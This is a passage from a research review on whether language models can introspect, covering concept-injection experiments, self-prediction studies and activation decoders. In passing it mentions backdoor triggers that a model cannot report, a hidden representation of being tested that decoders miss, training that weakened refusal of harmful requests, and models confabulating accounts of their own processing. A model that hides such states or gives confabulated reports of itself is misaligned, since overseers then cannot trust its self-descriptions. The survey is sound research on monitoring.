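$$\text{corr}(\Delta_{\text{asked}}^{A}, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^{A}) > \text{corr}(\Delta_{\text{asked}}^{A}, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^{B})$$

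This alone isn't enough, because $B$ may simply have different knowledge, so the researchers accounted for how similar the two models' probabilities were. Some pairs were very similar models that developers had trained in the same way from different random starting points.

The models did well on both measures of grammar, but the two measures never correlated above 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to the other models would predict. The researchers found the same when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text, using Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random words.

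These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who found an advantage only after thousands of training examples. Before training, their models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Song and colleagues tested only models without such training.

GPT-4o may also predict Llama poorly because the two models learn different things from the same examples. Binder and colleagues didn't test a near-twin of Llama trained on Llama's behaviour, which might have done as well as Llama itself. Their second experiment partly answers this concern by showing that the model's predictions changed along with its behaviour.

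The questions differed too. A model can predict its next word by starting to produce it, but it has no equally direct way to compare the probabilities of two whole sentences. Song and colleagues also asked which sentence was better English, which isn't a question about the model. A model that knows English grammar should answer correctly even where its probabilities favour the wrong sentence. The study is therefore strong evidence that such answers don't reveal a model's probabilities, but weaker evidence that a model couldn't report them if asked.

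### Training models to explain themselves

Further training might make models' explanations match their computation, even if ordinary training doesn't. Betley and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler case, in which models learned a behaviour from examples that never described it. Models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure.

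The models can't have copied these descriptions from the examples, but they may not have examined their own dispositions either. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, note that training a model to take risks may also train it to describe itself as a risk-taker. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' original training text may have linked insecure code with admissions of writing it. A researcher could test this by trying to remove the risky behaviour without directly training the self-description. If the model's self-description depends on its disposition, the model should then stop calling itself risk-seeking.

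Plunkett and colleagues used preferences that a model could hardly guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The person always chose the option with the higher total:

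$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is that attribute's weight. The researchers gave the models 50 choices for each person but never the weights. They then used new choices to work out the weights each model was actually using, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
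|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences, asked of the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned preferences, asked of the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers hadn't trained, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' scores rule out common sense as the source of the reports about learned preferences. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because each conversation was separate. But they may have learned from the examples what Macbeth likes, just as they could learn facts about any other character, and another model could probably learn the same from those examples. The reports would then not be introspective by Binder and colleagues' definition, because the information was available in the training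 data.

The last two rows avoid this problem because the researchers had not trained those preferences. Common sense could still help the models here, however, and training on reports might have taught them to state sensible weights more precisely. A useful control would be to ask a different model to estimate the same weights. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether their models introspected.

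In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues used experiments to establish facts about a target model, then trained both a copy of the target and a different model to state those facts. In one task, they added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the trained models had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and to what. In another, they replaced some of the target's activations with activations from a different sentence, and the trained models had to predict the effect on the target's output.

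| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The figures are the shares of predictions that were completely correct. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. Like many models in the hint studies, it rarely acknowledged the hint's influence, but training largely corrected this.

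The trained copy had a large advantage on hints, whereas Binder and colleagues found that Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's susceptibility to hints and follow-ups. One possible reason is that GPT-4o was much stronger than the outside model here, Llama 3.1 8B, and could make up for not having Llama's knowledge of itself. The copy may also have simulated answering the question without the hint, which is easier than simulating a reply to "Are you sure?".

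A third task suggests that the advantage comes from similarity between models. The trained models received a direction from Llama 3.1 8B's activations and had to describe what it represented, as a learned decoder does. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, but the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, a difference small enough to be chance. Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B improved from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained it to convert the smaller model's activations into a form close to its own.

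So a closely related model can explain the target about as well as a copy of the target can, at least on this task. The copy's success shows that its parameters are useful for describing the target, but not that it observes its own computation as it happens. In all three tasks, the researchers trained the explainer but not the target, so the copy learned to describe the model it started from, which may differ from the model it became.

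## Model reports of injected concepts

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may only have learned facts about itself. Concept injection tests more directly whether a model can report its current state. Researchers choose a concept, add a vector representing it to the model's activations, and ask the model what it notices.

If a user asks Claude what is on its mind and it answers "the ocean", no one can tell whether that is right. In an injection experiment, the researcher knows which concept she added, at which layer and how strongly. She can also run the same text without the injection, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the activations.

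An experimenter can check whether a report names the injected concept, but not the rest of the report. When researchers injected vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation" into Claude Opus 4.1, its reports also included claims of emotional reactions to them, which the experiment could not confirm. A vector may also carry associations for the model beyond the intended concept.

### Lindsey's procedure

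In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes". The prompt introduced the user as a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. After the model agreed to take part, the researcher asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey started adding the vector just before this question and stopped at the end of the model's answer.

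Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer passed if it was coherent and claimed a detection before naming the right concept. It failed if the model claimed a detection only after writing the concept word, because the model could then have inferred the injection from its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection on the publicly released models. Their actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%.

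Lindsey tested two simple explanations for these reports. Injections might make a model say "yes" to anything, so he injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. Injecting "bread" might also make a model more likely to mention bread, and claiming a detection would let it do so. He therefore told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

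The result depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of it.

Lindsey also injected random vectors, which have no known meaning. Opus 4.1 detected these less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength. The concepts it named for random vectors and for reversed concept vectors included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. He suspects that the model made up these concepts, although it may have correctly detected an injection.

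### A planted intention

Claude's claim that it had meant to write "bread" comes from an experiment on whether models consult their earlier activations when they aren't directly asked to introspect. Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, forced its reply to be an unrelated word, and then asked whether it had meant to say that word.

Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and forced words. The model said it had meant to write the forced word more often when he had added that word's vector to its activations while it read the sentence than when he had added vectors for other words. Adding the right vector later, during the question about intent, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations from before the forced word, and a general tendency to talk about the injected concept can't explain it. Lindsey suggests that the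 model compares what it wrote with what it had been about to write.

The effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts did not produce it, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

When Opus 4.1 accepted a forced word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. It stood by one plausible explanation but backed away from another that was very strange. People in Johansson and colleagues' experiment similarly gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. But they often accepted the swap without any further manipulation, whereas Claude usually denied having intended the forced word unless Lindsey had also injected a matching concept into its activations. Even when its claim to have intended the word had a basis in those activations, its reasons for choosing the word were confabulated.

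### Detection without identification

Lindsey's main score requires a model both to detect an injection and to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and naming separately in two large open models, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more. They varied the injection's layer and strength, and counted only coherent answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with an injection | 61,575 | 26,272 |
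| Detection rate at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct identification at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were few trials, so the actual false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. Even so, both models detected injections much more often than they could name the injected concepts.

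Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (75%) were "apple". The next most common was "dog", at 6%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete, more positive and more common than the injected concepts. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives that answer 97% of the time when simply asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald don't explain why "apple" was also the most common wrong guess for Llama, which almost never gives that answer when asked to name a word.

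They argue that if models had some access to the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should be related to it. This argument is weak because the grader had instructions to count related guesses as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", so near misses couldn't appear among the wrong guesses. But the low identification rates are stronger evidence against such access, since neither model scored above 14% even with this generous grading.

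Three further experiments suggest that the models detect an injection first and work out its content later. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's correct identifications by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detections by up to 11.4. The two increases were closer for Llama, at 9.3 and 7.8 points. There were still no false alarms, so the odd word alone did not make the models report an injection. But once a model had detected something, the word gave it a good guess at the concept.

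Next, they stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it during Qwen's answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. This suggests that when injection at those layers continued through the answer, Qwen probably named the concept mainly because the vector was making that word more likely as it wrote. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some information about it must have carried over from the question.

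In the last experiment, Qwen's wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into its answer. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for layer 35. Qwen seems to have produced a default guess unless the injection had time to push it towards the right word.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is real but "content-agnostic": the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves. A correct name produced by the continuing injection is like the answer "love" in Lindsey's thought experiment. It is grounded, but producing it needn't involve recognizing the state.

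### Hands, cows and other models

Some of the apparent detections may not be real either. Lederman and Mahowald found, as Lindsey had, that injections rarely changed answers to plain factual questions. (An exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen said "yes" in 22.7% of trials.) But injections had much larger effects on answers to questions that resembled the original prompt.

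In one version, a researcher told Qwen that he could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half of the trials. When an unrelated concept was injected at layer 30, Qwen reported feeling hands 29% of the time. In another version, the question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials with an injection, and never without one. At the same layers, it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often, roughly 30% to 60% of the time. The higher rate suggests that Qwen was responding to the question about injected thoughts in particular, but a substantial part of that rate could come from a general readiness to agree that something strange is happening.

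Qwen's claim about hands depends on its activations, since it appears only when there is an injection, but those activations have nothing to do with hands. A test of grounding therefore has to check whether a claim responds more to the kind of state it describes than to other disturbances, not just whether it depends on activations.

Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the other model in it had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. When the injection was into their own activations, at many layers the models said "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. At the early layers, they said "yes" much more often about themselves, which Lederman and Mahowald first took as evidence of direct access. They later gave Qwen an equally long transcript that was supposedly about Qwen itself, and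 its detection rate was just as low as for the other model. The length of the prompt probably caused much of the difference, and they withdrew their earlier interpretation. In a shorter version, Qwen still said "yes" more often about itself at many layers, but Lederman and Mahowald are less confident about what this means.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought in this condition too.

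This mistake is partly understandable, because the model could only report an injected thought or nothing unusual, and the prompt had pushed it towards a concept. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama still performed near chance and tended to answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. If so, a model could confabulate even the cause of the irregularity, taking "an injected thought" from the question just as it takes "apple" from its defaults.

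### The entropy objection

Models might also report injected concepts without detecting them. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post about experiments on 14 open models, argues that injections make models less certain of any answer. A model is normally very likely to answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts. If an injection makes "no" less likely, the model will sometimes say "yes", and the vector will then make it likely to name the right concept.

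The post also explains how Lindsey's control questions could have missed this. Let $d$ be the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". If these are the only two possible answers, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose an injection raises $d$ by 4. For a question about injected thoughts where $d$ starts at −3, the probability of "yes" goes from 5% to 73%. For a question such as "Is the Earth flat?", where $d$ might start at −10, it goes from about 0.005% to 0.25%. The injection raises both scores equally, but a researcher who counts answers would see the effect only in the first case.

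The post therefore compares the scores directly. Across the 14 models, injections raised $d$ by about the same amount for the question about injected thoughts as for factual questions, though individual models differed widely in both directions. Answers moved most towards "yes" on the questions where models had initially favoured "no" most strongly, and in several models, answers to questions with an obvious "yes" answer moved towards "no". A general loss of certainty would produce both shifts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) similarly found that a general shift towards "yes" fully accounted for the apparent detections in Llama 3.1 8B, but cautioned that larger models may not have this problem.

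The objection is serious for small models and for any study that only counts "yes" answers, but it can't explain all the results. If an injection only moves $d$ from a negative value towards zero, the probability of "yes" can approach 50% but not exceed it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a 97% detection rate for the concept "trees" in Google's Gemma 3 27B, one of the models in the post. Lederman and Mahowald also examined the internal scores on factual questions, and in their two large models injections mostly made "no" *more* likely relative to "yes". The post found the opposite pattern in many models, so the effect of an injection probably depends on the model, layer and strength.

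### Finding the disturbed token

A better way to avoid a bias towards "yes" is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and added a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers read its choice from the first token of its answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue, and no other model had to grade the answer.

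| Model | Right token named, with an injection | "None" answered, without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. A general loss of certainty could spread a model's answers more evenly across the tokens, but it wouldn't favour the right one. Accuracy fell below chance with injected random vectors of the same size, so the models weren't simply finding the largest disturbance.

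These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and the results varied widely among them. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a location in about 87% of trials without an injection. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary tests, so the figures overstate how well the models would do with an average concept.

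Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. "Gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a location, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which location it reported. The researchers then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one token, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the token from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the token from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

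This is good evidence that models can use information about a disturbance in their own activations, even small models whose answers to yes-or-no questions are unreliable. It doesn't show that they know what the disturbance means, since they never had to name the concept and could have done the task just by noticing which token seemed out of place.

### How models come to deny an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They used a replacement model made of features, as in the study of how Claude adds. Some late features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of earlier features each respond to an injection in some direction, and together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

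To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They measured identification separately, by starting the model's answer with a claim of detection and letting it fill in the concept. Resetting the gates lowered identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model could still name many concepts that it would have denied detecting. In the reverse experiment, they injected nothing but set the gates to their values from an injection trial, and Gemma reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

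The gates seem to develop when developers train a model to be an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 42% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its claims didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. In OLMo, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, training on examples of good answers wasn't enough to prevent false alarms, which fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

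The same process may also make models too likely to say "no". Macar and colleagues suspected that models which learn to refuse certain requests also learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma both detected the injection and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%, so in most of its detections it still named the wrong concept or none.

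In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt could have a similar effect. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The text of that exchange was the same in every trial, so the model could detect the injection only from its stored activations. With a plain description of the experiment, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

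The information was still present under the plain prompt. The researchers converted the activations at each layer directly into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. With an injection, the probability of "yes" became very high around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald's models showed a similar pattern when they denied an injection. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than it was without an injection.

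A denial can therefore be as uninformative as the guess "apple". With the plain prompt, Qwen almost always answered "no" whether or not a concept had been injected. Its answer did not depend on the state it described, even though the middle layers contained a clear signal.

But an encouraging document doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen was most accurate, at 84%, when the prompt was meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model could answer that question just because the concept was still active, without recognising that anyone had interfered. Qwen also did about equally well when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its parameters and asked whether it could detect this. Like the results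 of Singh and colleagues, this suggests that the model's explanation of the cause comes from the prompt.

### How much of the content gets through

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results also challenge the view that models detect injections without access to their content. The researchers gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and asked which one they had injected. Qwen had to answer with a number, so an injection of "death" couldn't produce the right answer just by making the word "death" more likely.

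They measured how much the answers revealed about the injected concept in bits. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would take

$$\log_2 9 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}$$

With the best prompt for identification, the answers provided 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept. Qwen gave a 99.9% probability to the right number for "programming" and 89% for "death", but it never identified "cats" or "bread". These figures come from layer 62, before the drop in the final layers, so they describe information inside the model more than what it would have told a user. With the same prompt, Qwen detected injections no better than chance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that the concept may persist in the activations without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

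*Introspection or entropy?* describes a test that favours the content-agnostic view. Its author asked models whether they detected an injected thought about a concept such as "oceans", while injecting either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades". If detection depended on content, models should have said "yes" more often when the concepts matched. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. The test is less informative for models that can't detect injections at all, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general ability to read the content of an injected thought.

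The two sets of results may fit together. Some early features in Gemma respond to particular concepts, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to interjections and other general signs of surprise. They all act on the same gates, so a gate's activity can reflect how strongly the model responded to an injection without indicating which concept caused it. This would also explain why some concepts are much easier to detect than others (Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never), even though the answer "yes" carries little information about content.

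On this account, the information needed to name the concept takes a route largely separate from detection. Giving the model a list of options, or continuing the injection while it writes, can bring that information into the answer. When the information doesn't reach the answer, the model gives a likely word instead. The evidence for this division is strongest in Qwen3-235B and Gemma. In the smaller Qwen model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (correlation 0.68), but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found no significant correlation in two larger models. No one outside Anthropic has been able to run the same tests on Claude Opus 4.1.

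### Training models to report injections

Models can get much better at this task with very little training. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations in every trial, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. In the training examples, Gemma named the concept when there was an injection and denied detecting anything when there wasn't. On 100 concepts not seen in training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. The rate of both detecting an injection and naming the concept correctly rose by 54.7 points.

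The trained vector helped even when the researchers injected the concept at a later layer than the vector, and the layers that mattered for detection stayed much the same. They conclude that the vector mainly makes Gemma more likely to report what it already detects. Identification improved less: when they began Gemma's answer with a claim that it had detected a concept and let it name the concept, the vector raised accuracy by only 21.9 points.

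Rivera and Africa went further and adjusted models' parameters. Macar and colleagues report that the best of these models detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, again on concepts it hadn't been trained on and with no false alarms. The training also made models worse at refusing harmful requests, which fits the finding that refusal and detection work against each other.

These gains are all in reporting vectors that researchers added, which is the kind of change the training examples rewarded the model for reporting. A model that has learned to report an injection of "bread" may still say that it adds numbers by carrying the 1, because nothing in the training compared that explanation with how the model adds.

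## Which failures the two sources share and which they do not

When an activation oracle can't work out its target's answer to an arithmetic problem, it often gives "10" or "12". When a language model can't identify an injected concept, it often gives "apple". These answers are specific and ordinary, and they tend to stay the same when the correct answer changes. Šekrst and Geld see a similar problem in NLA descriptions and models' written reasoning, where training produces text that accompanies a process and readers take the text as a report on that process.

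The argument that decoders and self-reports fail for a common reason has three premises:

1. Both come from language models that can write a fluent account whatever the evidence.
2. The evidence they can use often leaves several answers open.
3. Their training doesn't penalize plausible but unsupported details enough.

If all three are true, both will fill gaps with whatever is usual. A standard rule of probability shows why:

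$$\frac{P(a \mid e)}{P(b \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid a)}{P(e \mid b)} \times \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two possible answers and $e$ is the evidence. Suppose "apple" is 200 times as likely as "granite" by default, and a model has evidence that fits "granite" 20 times better than it fits "apple". "Apple" is still 10 times as likely. Models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training them to predict text rewards guesses of this kind.

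### Fluency without evidence

The NLA with the false warm start shows that fluency depends little on truth. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports the verbalizer's loss after the warm start, which measures how badly it predicts the words of the descriptions it is learning to write. The loss was 1.43 for deliberately false descriptions and 1.39 for normal ones, so the verbalizer learned to write both almost equally well. The experimenters found this surprising and couldn't explain it.

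Models almost never claim to detect an injected thought when there isn't one. They answer "no", even though they could easily invent one, such as a thought about the ocean. So being able to write a fluent account doesn't by itself cause a model to write a false one.

This restraint seems to apply only to the decision whether to report something. In Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers began Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. Even when no thought had been injected, Claude's most likely next word was "elephant", which supplied content for the detection already claimed.

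A verbalizer is always in this position, because its prompt requires an explanation of four or five snippets and doesn't offer the option of saying that the vector is unclear. The first premise therefore holds for both sources, but a model reporting on itself can decline to answer, while most decoders haven't been trained to.

### Evidence that leaves the answer open

If an activation settled how to describe it, two decoders should describe it similarly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with an existing activation oracle and an NLA. Given the same activation, they produced answers that shared only a minority of their concepts. This fits the second premise but doesn't prove it, because one activation holds a lot of information and the decoders may have described different true parts of it.

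Other results suggest that missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. Chalnev's decoder gave default numbers for arithmetic problems even though a simple probe could read the first digit of the answer from the same activations. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles named the wrong secret word while their own activations still contained information about the right one. Claude misdescribed how it adds, even though a self-report can draw on many more activations than a decoder receives.

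A defender of the premise can reply that it concerns only the evidence a source can *use*. But any mistake could then count as a failure to use the evidence, which risks making the premise impossible to refute. To avoid this, researchers need a separate way to find out which information a model can use in its answers.

### Training that tolerates unsupported detail

Reconstruction training quickly removed the sentence about destroying Carthage, so training penalizes some unsupported content. But it is less likely to remove an invented detail that varies with the text, because such a detail can help the reconstructor.

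If weak penalties contribute to confabulation, stronger ones should reduce it. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found that a bonus for matching the text more than tripled the share of names and numbers that the text supported. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the decoder's job between two models. The first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and they trained it to prefer reconstructions that preserved the original's meaning and wording. The second, which they didn't train, answers questions about the reconstruction. Across six types of text, their method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points more often.

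With this method, a user can also read the reconstructed text and check whether it supports the answer. But the method makes text inversion the goal. If a model internally represents that it might be in a test, and the text contains no trace of this, even a perfect reconstruction won't reveal it.

Training that checks answers against known facts also reduces errors in self-reports. After brief training on known injections, models named injected concepts far more often. The third premise is therefore well supported for both decoders and self-reports, but developers can seldom train this way on the claims that matter most, because they don't know the correct answers.

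### What a model can put into words

The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives researchers a way to find out which information a model can use in a report. It estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words that the model is likely to write, either immediately or later. The researchers calculated this effect at many positions in 1,000 texts and took the average:

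$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into token scores in the model's usual way. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would tend to make the model output across many contexts.

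The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. An activation's "J-space" component is the part that a small number of these directions can reproduce. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this component typically involved about 25 directions at a time and never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

The J-space component is small but has a large effect on what Claude reports. The researchers made concept vectors in the same way as for concept injection and split each into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component held a median of 6–7% of a vector's variance. They then had Claude think of something in a category, such as a sport, and used one of the two parts to swap its choice for an alternative. With the changes scaled to the same size, the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space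 components, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

Part of this result follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The small effect of the rest of the vector is less obvious. In this experiment, that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the rest of the vector from changing the J-space component in later layers.

Information can also guide what Claude does without passing through the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". Claude then called the passage French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

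In another test, Claude had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude correctly answered 46. The question had brought the count into a form that Claude could report. A correct answer to a later question therefore doesn't show that the information was reportable during the original task.

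These results suggest an explanation for Claude's false account of how it adds. In a calculation with several steps, $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. Claude may be able to report intermediate results like these but not the process that produces each one, so it may describe the method taught in school instead. No one has tested this by applying the lens to the original addition problem.

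The researchers also tested what happens when this information is missing by removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words that Claude was already likely to say next. On ordinary text, Claude usually remained fluent. Where a prediction depended on something it had to infer, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist, it tended to give a plausible but generic continuation. This is close to a direct demonstration of the common cause, since Claude filled in what is usual when specific information was removed.

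Decoders might be able to describe more than the target can report, since they receive the whole activation. NLAs have reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the 10% of variance in the J-space, but the two figures come from different models and methods. An NLA can also have a high FVE without describing everything it reconstructs. For example, if a description identifies a text's language as Spanish, the reconstructor can fill in features of Spanish grammar that the description leaves out.

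Both sources may be unable to report some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The model may be unable to say what the trigger is, even if other methods can find it in the model's activations. The researchers are unsure whether an NLA would detect the trigger, because the verbalizer may need the same ability to put internal information into words.

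### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words. Its output is a list, which may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the output is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether these layers contain nothing reportable or the lens can't decode them.

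*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, calls the lens a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and falsely show others. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the paper's results in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" at ambiguous sentences, such as lines that might be poetry. They suspect that English-language models have similar states, which the lens can't show because English has no single token for them. If so, a concept could look impossible to verbalize only because the vocabulary has no token for it.

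Newer methods move this boundary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a direction for a whole phrase and measures how well it fits an activation. As a check, the researchers keep the list of phrases fixed and swap the activation to see whether the ranking changes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens add a lot of noise to the lens's average. Their "J++" version groups similar activations, averages each group separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

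The lens is also a useful contrast to decoders because it scores each word with a fixed calculation on the activation. Its list can be wrong or noisy, but the lens can't add a sentence about motives to make the list more coherent. A person reading the list may still add such an explanation.

### The shared failures compared

| Failure | Learned decoders | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Default content | Yes. One oracle gave "10" and "12" for every arithmetic problem. | Yes. "Apple" is the most common wrong guess in two large models. |
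| Following cues in the question | Yes, if they answer questions. One agreed that New Zealand's currency was the shekel. NLAs receive no question. | Yes. Models often reported an injected thought after a prompt said they were obsessed with a concept. |
| Borrowed general knowledge | Yes. A decoder credited its target with facts that only the decoder had learned. | Yes. Claude described the school method of addition. |
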